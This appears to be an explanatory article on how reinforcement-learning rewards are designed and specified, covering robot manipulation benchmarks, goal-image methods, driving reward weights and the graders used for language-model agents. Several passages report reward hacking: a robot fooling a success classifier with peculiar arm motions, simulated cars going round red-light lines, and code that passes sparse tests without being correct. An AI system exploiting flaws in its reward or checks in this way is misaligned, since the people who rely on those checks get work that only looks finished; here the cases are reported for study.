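| Soft Modularization | 71.4% | 84.9% |
| PaCo | 26.2% | 73.6% |
| MOORE | 61.4% | 83.2% |

With the same reward for both, Soft Modularization scored higher than MOORE, by ten percentage points with V1 and by less than two with V2. An earlier publication had reported 88.7% for MOORE and 71.8% for Soft Modularization, but the MOORE result came from the V2 reward and the Soft Modularization result from V1.

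Researchers train methods on this benchmark's reward but compare them by success rate, which makes sense because a reward can rank an arm that never succeeds above one that often does. Suppose the reward is 6 per step while the arm holds the block above the bin, 10 once the block is in, and 1 if it lands on the floor. An arm that never lets go averages 6, while one that lets go and hits the bin half the time averages 5.5. The best policy is still to put the block in every time.

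### When help along the way is harmless

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out what kind of extra reward can't change the ranking. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which might be higher the closer the block is to the bin. When the robot moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives the original reward plus

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

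Over a whole attempt, each potential enters twice, once when the robot arrives in a state and once when it leaves, and the two cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

All that remains is the potential of the starting state, which is the same whatever the robot does. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount. (If attempts end, the potential of the final state has to be zero. Otherwise the designer is paying for where the robot stops.)

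Suppose the block is two squares from the bin, γ is 0.9, and the potential is minus the number of squares left. Pushing it straight there earns extra rewards of 1.1 and 1, which add up to 2 after discounting. If the robot first pushes the block one square the wrong way, the extra rewards are −0.7, 1.2, 1.1 and 1, which also add up to 2 after discounting. The detour earns no more in extra rewards, and it delays the reward for reaching the bin.

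Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that if an extra reward doesn't have this form, there is some environment in which it makes a worse policy look best. The reaching penalty in the Meta-World code doesn't have this form, because it penalizes the arm for its distance from the block at every step, whether or not the distance has changed. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the penalty leaves the best policy unchanged, though the code may still work on any particular task.

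The theorem also helps separate the task from the training aids. An extra reward in this form can speed up learning a great deal or slow it down, but it carries no information about what the person wants. It therefore can't correct an original reward that was wrong, and the designer still has to define what counts as having the block in the bin.

### Rewards from pictures of success

Most people would find it easier to show a robot a finished job than to write a formula for it. One approach is to train a network, called a classifier, on pictures of the finished and the unfinished task. The classifier outputs the probability that a picture shows success, and that probability serves as the reward.

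Singh describes a case where this failed. A robot had to push a green object onto a red marker. It learned instead to move its arm in a peculiar way that made the classifier output a probability of 1.0, even though the task was not complete. The training pictures included no such failure, and it is hard to see how anyone could photograph every possible failure in advance.

Singh and his colleagues' method, VICE (variational inverse control with events), collects examples of failure during training. It trains the policy to maximise the classifier's output, then retrains the classifier to distinguish the person's pictures of success from whatever the policy has just produced. It repeats these steps until the classifier can no longer distinguish the two sets. If the policy exploits an error in the classifier, the results soon join the examples of failure, so the exploit stops working.

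VICE needed thousands of pictures of success. A later version starts with about 80, and a person labels another 25 to 75 pictures as success or failure during training. With it, a real robot learned in one to four hours to push a mug onto a coaster, put a book into an empty slot on a shelf, and drape a cloth over a box without wrinkles. For the cloth, Singh also tried a written reward based on the gripper's distance from its final position. The robot moved its gripper to that position in a straight line and didn't drape the cloth.

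The cloth is the best case for learned rewards, because most people can recognise a wrinkle but few could define one in pixels. However, the person only answers yes or no, and the classifier produces all the values in between. An output of 0.6 might mean that the cloth is slightly wrinkled, or that it is perfect but the light has changed, and the policy receives the same reward either way.

Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov, in *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, a paper from 2021, leave out the separate reward. Their classifier takes a state and an action and estimates whether the robot will solve the task later on. The pictures of success get the label 1. For every other step nobody knows the right label, so the program works one out from its own estimate for the following step. If that estimate is $C$, and $w = C/(1-C)$, the label is

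$$y = \frac{\gamma w}{1+\gamma w}$$

For instance, if the next step has an estimate of 0.5 and γ is 0.99, this step gets a label of about 0.497. Confidence spreads backwards this way from the finished task to the steps that lead to it.

Eysenbach and colleagues tested this method on seven simulated tasks, with 200 examples of the finished state for each. It outperformed the earlier methods on all seven. On many, such as picking a block out of a bin and hammering in a nail, the earlier methods made no progress. Eysenbach (2021) notes in *Recursive Classification* that earlier research on the hammer task used a reward with terms for the distance from hand to hammer, the distance from hammer to nail, and whether the nail had gone in.

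The paper's title describes the method as replacing rewards, but one of its theorems shows that, in an environment with a finite number of states, the method does the same calculation as ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward of $(1-\gamma)\,p(e=1 \mid s)$, where $p(e=1 \mid s)$ is the probability that state $s$ solves the task. Nobody has to write down that probability, but Eysenbach and colleagues still used the written rewards that came with the tasks to compare the methods.

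They also show that examples of success don't determine this probability. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(e=1 \mid s) = \frac{p_U(s \mid e=1)\;p_U(e=1)}{p_U(s)}$$

The pictures show how often each state appears among the successes, but not $p_U(s)$, how often the person was in that state at all. Suppose someone provides 100 pictures of a tidied room, 80 with the toys on a high shelf and 20 with them on a low one. If she used the high shelf 100 times and the low shelf 20 times, the high shelf worked 80% of the time and the low shelf always worked, so the low shelf should get the higher reward. But she would have the same pictures if she had used the high shelf 80 times and the low shelf 100 times. In that case the high shelf always worked and the low shelf worked 20% of the time, so the high shelf should get the higher reward.

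The method therefore has to assume how often she visits each state, and the simplest assumption is that she visits it as often as the robot does. Eysenbach and colleagues note that this fails if she tidies at eye level while the robot works near the floor, because the robot will then treat high shelves as better, even if it can barely reach them. Their alternative is to assume the worst about how often she visited each state, which gives the robot a reason to learn to reach many of the examples, not only the easiest. The researcher's choice of assumption therefore determines part of the reward.

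### Learning from a single goal

Liu and colleagues reduce the person's part to a single observation of the finished task, such as the block lying in the left-hand bin. They give the program no examples of partial success and no easier goals to practise on. Calling the goal state $s^*$, the aim is to find a policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\rho^{\pi}(s^*) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,p^{\pi}_t(s_t = s^*)$$

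where $p^{\pi}_t(s_t = s^*)$ is the probability of being in the goal state at step $t$. (For positions that vary continuously it is a probability density.) Roughly, the program should spend as much time as possible at the goal, and time soon counts for more than time later.

At first the program has never been at the goal, so it can't estimate this directly. It learns instead which actions lead to which later states, using whatever states it does reach:

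1. The robot makes one attempt with its policy aimed at $s^*$, and the program stores every state and action.
2. The program picks a stored state $s$ and action $a$, then looks a random number of steps ahead and notes the state it finds there. With γ at 0.99, it looks about 100 steps ahead on average. That later state is a true match for $s$ and $a$. Later states taken from other pairs serve as false matches.
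3. One network, the state-action encoder, turns $s$ and $a$ into a list of 64 numbers, $\phi(s,a)$. A second network, the goal encoder, turns a later state $s_f$ into another list of 64 numbers, $\psi(s_f)$. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives a score, $\phi(s,a)^{\top}\psi(s_f)$.
4. Training adjusts both encoders so that the true match scores higher than the false ones.
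5. Training adjusts the policy to choose actions with a high score for a given goal, with a small bonus for keeping its choices varied. The next attempt then begins.

The quantity that step 4 increases is called the *infoNCE* objective:

$$\log\frac{e^{\phi(s,a)^{\top}\psi(s_f^{(1)})}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\phi(s,a)^{\top}\psi(s_f^{(j)})}}$$

Here $s_f^{(1)}$ is the true match and the rest are false. The fraction works like a guess about which candidate is the real one. With four candidates that all score 0, the true one gets a quarter. If its score rises to 2 while the others stay at 0, it gets 71%. (Liu and colleagues also subtract a small penalty that keeps the scores from growing too large.)

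After training, the score equals $\log Q(s,a,s_f) - \log \rho(s_f)$. The first term measures how likely the robot is to be in $s_f$ later if it takes action $a$ now, and the second measures how common $s_f$ is overall. For a fixed goal, the second term is the same for every action, so the action with the highest score is the one most likely to lead to the goal. The robot therefore chooses the $a$ that maximises $\phi(s,a)^{\top}\psi(s^*)$.

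This builds on contrastive reinforcement learning, an earlier method in which the robot practised on goals of varying difficulty. Liu and colleagues changed only step 1, so that the robot always aims at the one hard goal. This doesn't sound promising, because the scores for a goal the robot has never seen ought to be meaningless. Liu says in a Princeton University article that people don't usually do this "because it seems like a stupid idea" (Schwarz, 2025, *Without feedback, AI systems learn to explore*).

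It worked on all four tasks in the study. Three used a simulated arm and the fourth was a maze:

| Task | Average number of attempts before the first success |
|---|---|
| Put a lid on a box | 3,197 |
| Move a block to the other bin | 9,329 |
| Find the way through a spiral maze | 11,724 |
| Put a peg into a hole | 15,895 |

The arm first learned to move its hand, then to nudge the object, and finally to pick it up. The method did considerably better than the version with goals of varying difficulty that a person had to choose. Liu and colleagues also tried a method that invents its own intermediate goals, and three variants of SAC, another standard training algorithm. One variant got a reward of 1 near the goal, one combined that reward with a way of learning from failed attempts, and one got a detailed reward, which for the arm was Meta-World's. These four methods rarely reached the goal,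 except that the one with intermediate goals succeeded in the maze.

SAC's reward rose during training, which Liu and colleagues took as a sign that they had set it up correctly. But an arm that had learned to hold the block and not let go would also produce a rising reward with hardly any successes.

The study shows that a detailed written reward isn't necessary for tasks like these, which many researchers would have doubted. However, it ran each method only five times per task, and only in simulation. Written rewards can still work for a robot arm, since PPO learned most of Meta-World's tasks from V2.

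### Why the robot explores

Liu and colleagues said they couldn't fully explain their result. The two encoders seemed to matter, because the method stopped working when they were merged into one network. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) found an explanation that involves a reward.

They assume that training makes $\phi(s,a)$ equal to the average of $\psi$ over the states that follow. An action's score for the goal $g$ is then an average of $\psi(s_t)^{\top}\psi(g)$ over later states, with nearer ones counting for more. Apart from a constant factor, that is a discounted return:

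$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\psi(s_t)^{\top}\psi(g)\right]$$

The reward at each step is the similarity between the goal encoder's representations of the current state and the goal. So a program without a written reward produces its own detailed one.

This reward changes as the robot learns. At the start, the encoder gives nearly every state a similar list of numbers, so nearly every state seems somewhat similar to the goal. Training gradually removes what the lists have in common from those of states the robot has visited, because the shared part doesn't help tell true matches from false ones. Those states become less similar to the goal, and the robot moves on to places it hasn't tried. Once the robot has reached the goal, the lists for states along the way become more similar to the goal's, and the robot starts to repeat the route.

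Bastankhah and colleagues tested this on mazes and on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between three pegs. They replaced the neural networks with a table that held a list of numbers for each state, and the program still explored well. When the table instead held a single similarity score for each pair of states, the program needed about 100 times as much experience. The exploration therefore seems to depend on the lists and how training compares them, not on a large network.

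In another test, they gave a patch of a maze the same numbers as the goal. The robot often made a detour through the patch, even on attempts when it later reached the real goal. A potential-based reward could not have made such a detour worthwhile. The program's self-generated reward drives exploration very well, but it isn't guaranteed to prevent these detours.

### Whether a reward is still there

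Liu and colleagues say that their robot never receives a reward, not even a sparse one, and it is true that no reward goes into the program. But they also point out that, when states are discrete, maximising $\rho^{\pi}(s^*)$ is equivalent to maximising the usual return with a reward of 1 in the goal state and 0 everywhere else. For continuous positions, the equivalent reward is the probability density of arriving at the goal on the next step. The objective is a single number that ranks every policy, so the method is an example of what Sutton's reward hypothesis describes.

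In Meta-World, a designer's code computes the reward by comparing the block's position with the goal at every step. In the single-goal method, the program estimates its chances from its own records, so no one has to write a reward, measure a distance or check for success during training. That is a real practical gain, but it doesn't show that the task came with a reward. The person supplied only a condition, "the world looks like this", and the objective turned it into a number.

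That step involved choosing γ, which Liu and colleagues describe as part of the problem and set to 0.99. Suppose one policy always reaches the goal at step 100 and stays there, while another gets there at step 20 but only half the time. The first has an objective of 0.37 and the second 0.41, so the program should prefer the one that fails half the time. With γ at 0.999, the values are 0.90 and 0.49, and the preference reverses. γ has to be chosen separately from the goal image, because a photograph of a block in a bin doesn't show how long the owner is prepared to wait.

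### What a goal image leaves out

A goal image shows how things should end up, but not how to get there. In the bin task, one of Liu and colleagues' robots learned to lift the block and drop it gently, while another pushed it against the wall of the bin and flicked it across. Schwarz reports that Liu saw a robot drop the block and hit it into the box like a table tennis ball. Rough handling is harmless with a plastic block in a simulation, but the owner of a wine glass would want the robot to move it gently, and the goal image would be the same either way.

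Some damage does show up in the final picture. If the robot breaks the glass, or knocks over a vase within view of the camera, the scene no longer matches the goal and the robot has failed. But an observation covers only what the sensors record. In Meta-World it consists of 39 numbers, mainly the positions of the gripper, up to two objects and the goal. A vase that isn't one of those objects could fall off the table without changing any of those numbers.

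With a sensor for breakages, the goal could be "block in the bin and nothing broken". That would help, but the goal would still treat a breakage as exactly as bad as leaving the block where it was. Suppose a fast robot delivers the block every time but breaks something on 5% of attempts, and a careful one never breaks anything but fails to deliver on 10%. The fast robot meets the combined goal more often, 95% of the time against 90%. Most people would probably rather put away one block in ten themselves than have something broken on one attempt in twenty. To express that preference, they would have to say how much worse a breakage is than a failed delivery.

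Bastankhah and colleagues gave every state in one room of a maze the negative of the goal's list of numbers, and the robot learned to reach the goal by other paths. Because they scale all the lists to the same length, each step in the room has a reward of −1 and the goal has a reward of 1. This is again a written reward, with the same two values as the grid with a goal square and a fire square. Marking a forbidden room may be easier than writing a whole reward function, but someone still decides what to forbid and how strongly.

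A single image can also specify too much. To match it, the robot has to leave the block at one exact spot in the bin and finish with its arm in one exact pose, though the person may not care about either. A set of examples can show which details don't matter. In Singh's experiment, the bookshelf had several empty slots, and the robot learned from pictures with different slots filled to use the nearest one.

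Even with one goal image, somebody has to decide how close to the goal counts as success, because a robot whose position varies continuously will never match it exactly. The single-goal method doesn't need a tolerance for training, but Liu and colleagues needed one to count successes. They counted an attempt if the robot came close enough to the goal at any moment, so a block that bounced into place and straight out again could pass.

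Tests in another benchmark, ManiSkill, are stricter. *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.place_sphere* counts a ball as placed only if it is on the bin, nearly motionless, and no longer in the gripper. For moving a cube to a target, *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.pick_cube* requires the cube to be within a set distance of the target and the robot to be still, but the robot may keep holding the cube.

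The ordinary meaning of the instruction settles some of this. Anyone who asks a robot to put a block in a bin wants the block to stay there after the robot lets go, so the bounce is a failure and the stricter test is closer to the instruction. The bin's walls also mark where "in" begins, as a hole does for a peg. Meta-World's code checks whether the block is within 5 cm of a point, but a designer could use the walls instead. Other tasks have no such boundary. Eysenbach's examples are whether a room is clean and whether a door is "sufficiently shut", which may depend on whether the person wants to keep out a draught or a burglar.

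## Driving and the weights on speed, comfort and crashes

A passenger going home in a self-driving taxi cares about reaching the right house, but also about how long the trip takes, how roughly the car brakes and whether it hits anything. A picture of the car parked outside the house would therefore be a poor goal, because it leaves out the journey. Instruments can measure time, braking and collisions, and might record a trip of 24 minutes and 11 kilometres with two hard brakes. A reward has to combine such measurements into a single number. Somebody must therefore decide how many minutes a hard brake is worth, because the car's instruments can't measure that.

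*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) adds fuel, wear, obedience to the law, and effects on other road users and the climate. Even a single quantity can be hard to define. If the reward for progress is the fraction of the route covered, a taxi that always stops halfway scores the same as one that finishes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Knox and colleagues would prefer the one that cancels for their own commutes. Breaking the law can lead to a fine, a day in court or time in prison, which have no common unit. Passengers, manufacturers, regulators and cyclists may also all want different weights.

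### Eight checks on published rewards

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. They included every one they could find from the leading robotics and machine learning venues, and some from respected venues that specialise in self-driving. They arbitrarily picked ten of the 19 to study closely, and asked the researchers for details missing from the publications. They applied eight checks to the rewards. Failing any of the first four means the reward has a fault, while failing any of the others is only a warning.

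| Check | What it asks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Does the reward encourage a way of driving, not just a result? | 13 of 19 did, and 2 more arguably did |
| Order of preference | Does it rank trips as people would? | 7 of 9 ranked a trip that crashes halfway above staying parked |
| Accepted risk | How likely can a crash be before staying parked scores higher? | All 9 accepted more risk than a drunk teenage driver poses |
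| Loopholes | Do trained cars earn reward by unwanted behaviour? | No blatant cases, one subtle one |
| Missing quantities | Does it leave out something people care about? | No count |
| Redundant quantities | Does it count the same outcome twice? | No count |
| Trial and error | Did the designers adjust it until the trained car drove well? | All 8 that described their process |
| Incomplete description | Does the publication omit part of the problem? | 9 of 10 |

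The second and third checks cover nine of the ten publications because the tenth used a task in which a collision seems impossible.

One of the seven papers that failed the second check introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. According to Knox and colleagues, its reward gives 1 point per metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 for total collision damage, the equivalent of 0.02 millimetres of progress. On a one-kilometre route, a car that is wrecked halfway ends with about 501 points, while a car that stays parked ends with 0.

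Finishing safely earns 1,003 points, so the best policy is still to avoid the crash. The wrong ranking matters when the car can't finish. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) describes an obstacle blocking a car's path. Another of the seven rewards subtracts 10 for a collision and 1 for every second. If a broken-down lorry blocks the road with 40 seconds left, the car loses 40 points by waiting and about 10 by driving into the lorry, which ends the episode.

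### The crash risk that a reward accepts

The third check uses the kind of gamble that measured $M$ for the traveller at the airport. Suppose a finished trip scores 100, staying parked scores 0 and a crash scores −300. If the chance of a crash is $q$, driving scores on average

$$100(1-q) - 300q = 100 - 400q$$

This equals the score for staying parked when $q$ is 100/400, or 25%. At any lower risk, the reward favours driving.

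Knox and colleagues convert this risk into a distance. At a 25% risk of crashing per trip, the car finishes three trips for every crash. If crashes happen halfway through a trip, the car covers 3.5 trip lengths per crash, or 35 kilometres if each trip is 10 kilometres long.

They did the same for the two published rewards that had passed the second check:

| Task | Finished trip | Staying parked | Crash | Accepted chance of a crash | Distance per crash |
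|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving among pedestrians | −31 | −120 | −2,342 | 3.8% | 1.02 km |
| Turning at an intersection | 0.8 | −1 | −10.1 | 16.5% | 0.11 km |

Their appendix lists −516 for the first crash, but the reward formula gives −2,342, and only −2,342 produces their 1.02 km. The 3.8% looks more cautious than the 25% in the example, but it applies to a trip of only 40 metres.

For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how far American drivers travel between police-reported crashes. Even under the reward for driving among pedestrians, a driver who crashes 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old would count as acceptable. This implies that the drunk teenager travels roughly 2,000 km per crash. They assume that alcohol multiplies the risk by 37, so a sober teenager would travel about 75,000 km per crash. To match the drunk teenager's crash rate on 10-kilometre trips,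 the penalty in the example would have to rise from 300 to about 20,000. To match the sober teenager's, it would have to rise to about 750,000.

The comparison is rough because police records miss many minor crashes, Knox and colleagues had to guess some of the trip lengths, and one of the nine rewards came from a racing game. But these problems are unlikely to account for a factor of 2,000.

### What is wanted and what helps the learner

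Designers have a reason to keep the crash penalty low. An untrained car crashes constantly, so a heavy penalty can teach it never to move. *DriveMind* (2025) reports that rewards containing only penalties produced cars that hardly moved. Another reward, with a large safety penalty, gave a comfortable but often overly cautious ride.

A low crash penalty may therefore help the car learn. But the penalty also defines how bad a crash is, and it is still far too low for that when training ends. Knox and colleagues suggest choosing the true penalty first, then starting training with a lower one and raising it to the full value as the car improves. This helps the car learn early on without changing the final task.

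Many other terms in these rewards mix the two purposes. One highway reward gives 0.5 for overtaking and subtracts 0.25 for changing lane and 10 for a crash. Forty overtakes with one lane change each therefore cancel out a crash, although few passengers value overtaking for its own sake. Another reward penalises every lane change, including one that gives an unpredictable pedestrian more room. The racing reward in the sample favours the middle of the track, and its designers noticed that their car stayed there even when a different line would have been faster.

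People want both low fuel use and safety, so if the weights on them are right, using a little more fuel to avoid a crash makes the trip better overall. Points for overtaking are only a training aid, and giving up safety to collect them makes the trip worse even as the total reward rises. Potential-based shaping, which can't change the ranking of policies, would make such aids harmless, but to use it a designer must first separate the aids from the task. None of the eight closely studied publications with shaping made that separation. *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (2026) comes closer, describing its progress term as guidance "especially early in training" and adjusting the term's weight as training goes on.

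Trial and error blurs the distinction further. Designers who adjust weights until the car drives well fit them to one learning algorithm and one length of training, as Meta-World's developers did with PPO. A longer training run or a better algorithm may exploit the same weights in ways nobody tested. Knox and colleagues accept trial and error when the designer is tuning an aid kept separate from the task, or when watching the car changes the designer's mind about what good driving is.

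### More recent driving rewards

In their review, Abouelazm and colleagues sort the terms in driving rewards into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. They found no industry standard that defines any of the four for use in a reward. The prevailing comfort standard, for example, covers vibrations that reach a passenger's spine. Nine of the publications they reviewed left comfort out. Most of the reviewed publications simply added the terms up, and many of those that used weights had tuned them by hand.

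Abouelazm and colleagues would rather rank the objectives than weight them. But a car that put safety strictly first would never move, since moving always adds some risk. The one system they describe with a strict order gives each objective a threshold, which a person has to set. They prefer a *rulebook*, which ranks rules by priority without thresholds, and the car looks for the action that breaks them least. This works well when it is acceptable to break a minor rule, such as by crossing a solid line to get round a fallen tree. It helps less in deciding what risk of hitting someone is small enough to ignore.

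Another approach drops most of the reward terms. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes CaRL, a method that mainly rewards completing the route and handles violations by ending the episode or multiplying the reward by a penalty factor. Designers have fewer weights to choose but still need to check the penalties. If a crash only ended the episode, a car that crashed halfway would keep its reward for half the route and score higher than a parked car.

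Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, still use a weighted sum. Their final system drives from camera images, and learns by imitating a "teacher" program that can see exact positions. Reinforcement learning trains the teacher in a simulator where it controls all the vehicles by default. Each vehicle gets its own random weights, which the teacher receives as an input, so a single policy learns to drive both recklessly and cautiously. To drive, it gets a fixed setting that Rowe and colleagues call the "careful driver". The main terms are:

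| Event | Reward in the careful setting |
|---|---|
| Reaching the goal | 1 |
| Hitting another vehicle | −3, and a further −0.1 for each metre per second of speed |
| Leaving the road | −3 |
| Running a red light | −1 |
| Harsh acceleration or jerk (a sudden change in acceleration) | −0.05 per step for each limit exceeded |
| Driving forwards at more than 2.5 metres per second | 0.0025 per second |
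| Reversing | −0.005 per second |
| Speeding | 0 |

There are also small terms for keeping to the lane and for time spent moving. Speeding has no weight in the careful setting, but the simulator caps the car's speed anyway. The weights in the table imply trade-offs that few passengers would have thought of. A step lasts 0.3 seconds, so 18 seconds of hard braking carries the same penalty as a collision at very low speed.

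Apart from the small terms, the 1 for arriving and the −3 for a collision are in the same ratio as the 100 and −300 in the example. At 10 metres per second the crash penalty is 4, so the accepted risk is one in five. A 20-second trip at that speed covers 200 metres, so this risk means one crash every 0.9 km, slightly worse than the best reward in Knox and colleagues' sample. Rowe and colleagues also score finished policies in their simulator by subtracting the rates of collisions and of leaving the road from the rate of completed trips. One crash then cancels one completed trip, so the accepted risk is 50%.

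### When the exact weight matters

A reward can fail this check badly and still produce a careful driver. Rowe and colleagues adapted their reward from an earlier system called Gigaflow, whose cars reportedly drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents in which a car hit something or left the road (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026, *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*). In ordinary traffic, avoiding a crash usually delays a car by a second or two and it still reaches its goal, so even a modest crash penalty is enough.

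Sisask and colleagues trained cars on a map of Tartu in Estonia, with random weights between 0 and 1 on leaving the road. Cars with weights near 0 left the road more often, but above 0.25 a higher weight made no difference. *Driving is a Game* (2025) similarly found that changing the weights had little effect on performance, while removing a term noticeably reduced it.

So the exact weights are less important in routine driving than one might conclude from Knox and colleagues' figures, just as the thermostat's penalty didn't matter while the boiler could keep up. They matter when driving safely means giving up a lot, for example when fog makes every trip risky or the only safe choice is to wait behind the lorry. The accepted-risk check covers this kind of choice because it concerns whether the car should set out at all, which can't be determined from simulated mileage in light traffic.

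Better weights also can't fix a reward term that measures the wrong thing. Sisask and colleagues penalised crossing a stop line while the light was red, but each line spanned only the lane entering the junction, so some cars learned to go round it through the oncoming lane. These detours accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they inspected in tests. A heavier penalty would have made the detour more attractive. They plan to penalise driving through the junction on red instead.

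### Asking people for the weights

Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, so that the terms need no further weights. Governments already do this for deaths. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation used $11.6 million as its *value of a statistical life*, which puts a price on small changes in the risk of dying. At that rate, a one-in-a-million risk of death is valued at $11.60, so a passenger who would pay $2 to get home five minutes sooner should accept an extra risk of about one in six million. This is about as close as driving gets to a ready-made exchange rate, but it is a single figure for a whole population, and it doesn't cover a passenger's fright when the driver brakes late.

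*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, August 2026) describes a three-step method for getting the weights from the people concerned, starting from a task described in ordinary words.

First, the designer lists objectives and keeps asking why each one matters. For example, avoiding traffic and avoiding roadworks both matter because they save time, which the designer can measure as the trip's duration in seconds.

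Second, an algorithm picks the set of measurements that costs least. It can leave out a quantity if the set already includes everything that directly causes it. If braking and cornering alone determined how satisfied passengers were, the designer could measure those and skip the survey. This also avoids counting one outcome twice. However, it moves the reward from results to ways of driving, which Knox and colleagues had warned against, and it is safe only if the designer has identified all the direct causes. A designer who replaced satisfaction with braking would penalise an emergency stop that saved a cyclist, even if the passenger was grateful for it.

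Third, the designer fits the weights by asking the person to choose between imaginary trips. Suppose only minutes and hard brakes matter, and one hard brake is as bad as somewhere between 0 and 8 extra minutes. She first chooses between a smooth 30-minute trip and a 26-minute trip with one hard brake. If she takes the smooth trip, a hard brake is worse for her than 4 extra minutes. She then chooses between the smooth 30-minute trip and a 24-minute trip with one hard brake. If she now takes the faster trip, a hard brake is less bad than 6 extra minutes. Each answer halves the range, so ten questions narrow it to about half a second. With more terms, each answer rules out a share of the remaining combinations of weights, and the number of questions grows only a little faster than the number of terms.

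### Whether the weights are found or made

Shi and Knox assume that the person has a true set of weights and that the questions reveal it. The answers can never conflict, because the method never asks anything that earlier answers have already settled. Shi and Knox count this as an advantage, but a passenger who tossed a coin each time would also end up with a weight on hard braking precise to half a second. The precision is therefore no evidence that she had such a weight beforehand, and the paper has no experiments with people that might provide such evidence.

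A designer could test this by asking some of the questions again a week later, with longer trips or different wording. If she would still accept about five extra minutes of travel to avoid a hard brake, the designer has measured a real preference. If her answer varies between one minute and nine, the number is a product of the questioning, as the accountant's price for meaningful work would have been if he had been forced to choose. The weighted sum also assumes that the fifth hard brake is exactly as bad as the first, but she might forgive one and not five. A designer who thought of this could add a separate term for repeated braking.

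Most people could probably give fairly consistent answers about braking, which they have felt many times. Crashes are harder because hardly anyone has a settled view on whether saving a minute is worth an extra risk of one in six million or one in thirty million. Pedestrians are also at risk and might give very different answers from passengers, and the method as described has no way to combine the two. Someone, perhaps a regulator, has to decide whose answers count before anyone can fit the weight on a crash.

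## Language-model agents and tasks graded after the fact

A language model, a program that reads and writes text, can take a request in everyday words, such as "find me a job" or "get me on an earlier flight." Developers call it an *agent* if it can also search, run code or change records. Because the agent produces text or a changed record rather than measurements like a car's speed and braking, the reward has to come from a *grader*, which scores what the agent did. Often the grader gives only one score, at the end, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

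Developers can train a grader on people's choices between answers, write a program that checks the answer, or write a list of criteria for another language model to apply.

### Rewards fitted to people's choices

In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a formula for ranking things that people have compared in pairs. Seventy years later, OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. People saw different answers to the same request and said which were better. A network called a *reward model* then learned to give every answer a number $r$, so that the probability of someone preferring answer $A$ to answer $B$ was as close as possible to

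$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

Once trained, the reward model can score new answers without a person judging them. If 73% of people prefer answer $A$ to another, $A$'s reward should be higher by ln(73/27), or about 1. The zero point of the reward scale is arbitrary, as it is for the traveller's utilities.

The size of the gap measures how reliably people choose $A$, not how much better $A$ is. Suppose 95% of people prefer an itinerary without a spelling mistake to the same itinerary with one, but only 60% prefer a safe connection to one that is too short, because the rest don't notice the problem. The gaps are 2.94 and 0.41, so the spelling mistake changes the reward about seven times as much as the short connection does. The gambles used to measure $M$ at the airport didn't have this problem, because the traveller said how much risk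 she would accept.

Fitting a reward to people's preferences can also hide their disagreements. Suppose one person ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No reward can reproduce this cycle. The best fit gives all three answers the same number and predicts an even split for each pair, though nobody thinks any two answers are equally good.

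### Answers that a program can check

Training a model on maths problems with known answers doesn't require a reward model. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model that was rewarded on maths problems for getting the final answer right and for laying it out properly. For programming problems, software ran the model's code on test cases. During training, the model's success rate on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

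*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) describes a stricter check: a formal proving system, software that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving program, began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs that human mathematicians had written over many years, then generated a hundred million more by working with such a system. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

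Proving a theorem is much like winning a game, because the rules determine whether a proof is valid and nobody has to decide how to weight different criteria. If a mathematician also wants a proof that students can follow, a proof checker can't measure that, because it accepts any valid proof, however confusing.

Tests of computer code are less complete. Suppose someone asks for a program that identifies leap years, and the tests cover 2023, 2024 and 2025. A program that picks every fourth year passes all of them and earns the full reward, but it wrongly counts 2100 as a leap year. The person who asked would call that a bug, and adding 2100 to the tests would catch it. Here the goal determines the right answer for every year, and the only problem is that the tests check too few years.

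For everyday errands, researchers usually have to build a simulated environment in which a program can check the result. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) uses a travel-planning benchmark in which agents search a local database of restaurants, attractions, places to stay and 3.8 million flight entries. The entries originally came from real services, but searching a local copy is fast and free, which matters when an agent practises thousands of times. A program then checks the finished plan against written rules, without anyone taking the trip.

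### Written lists of criteria

Many requests, such as a question about a swollen ankle, have no answer that a program can look up. A *rubric* breaks a good answer into criteria, and a second language model, the judge, decides which ones the answer meets. A common way to combine them is a weighted average:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, c_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

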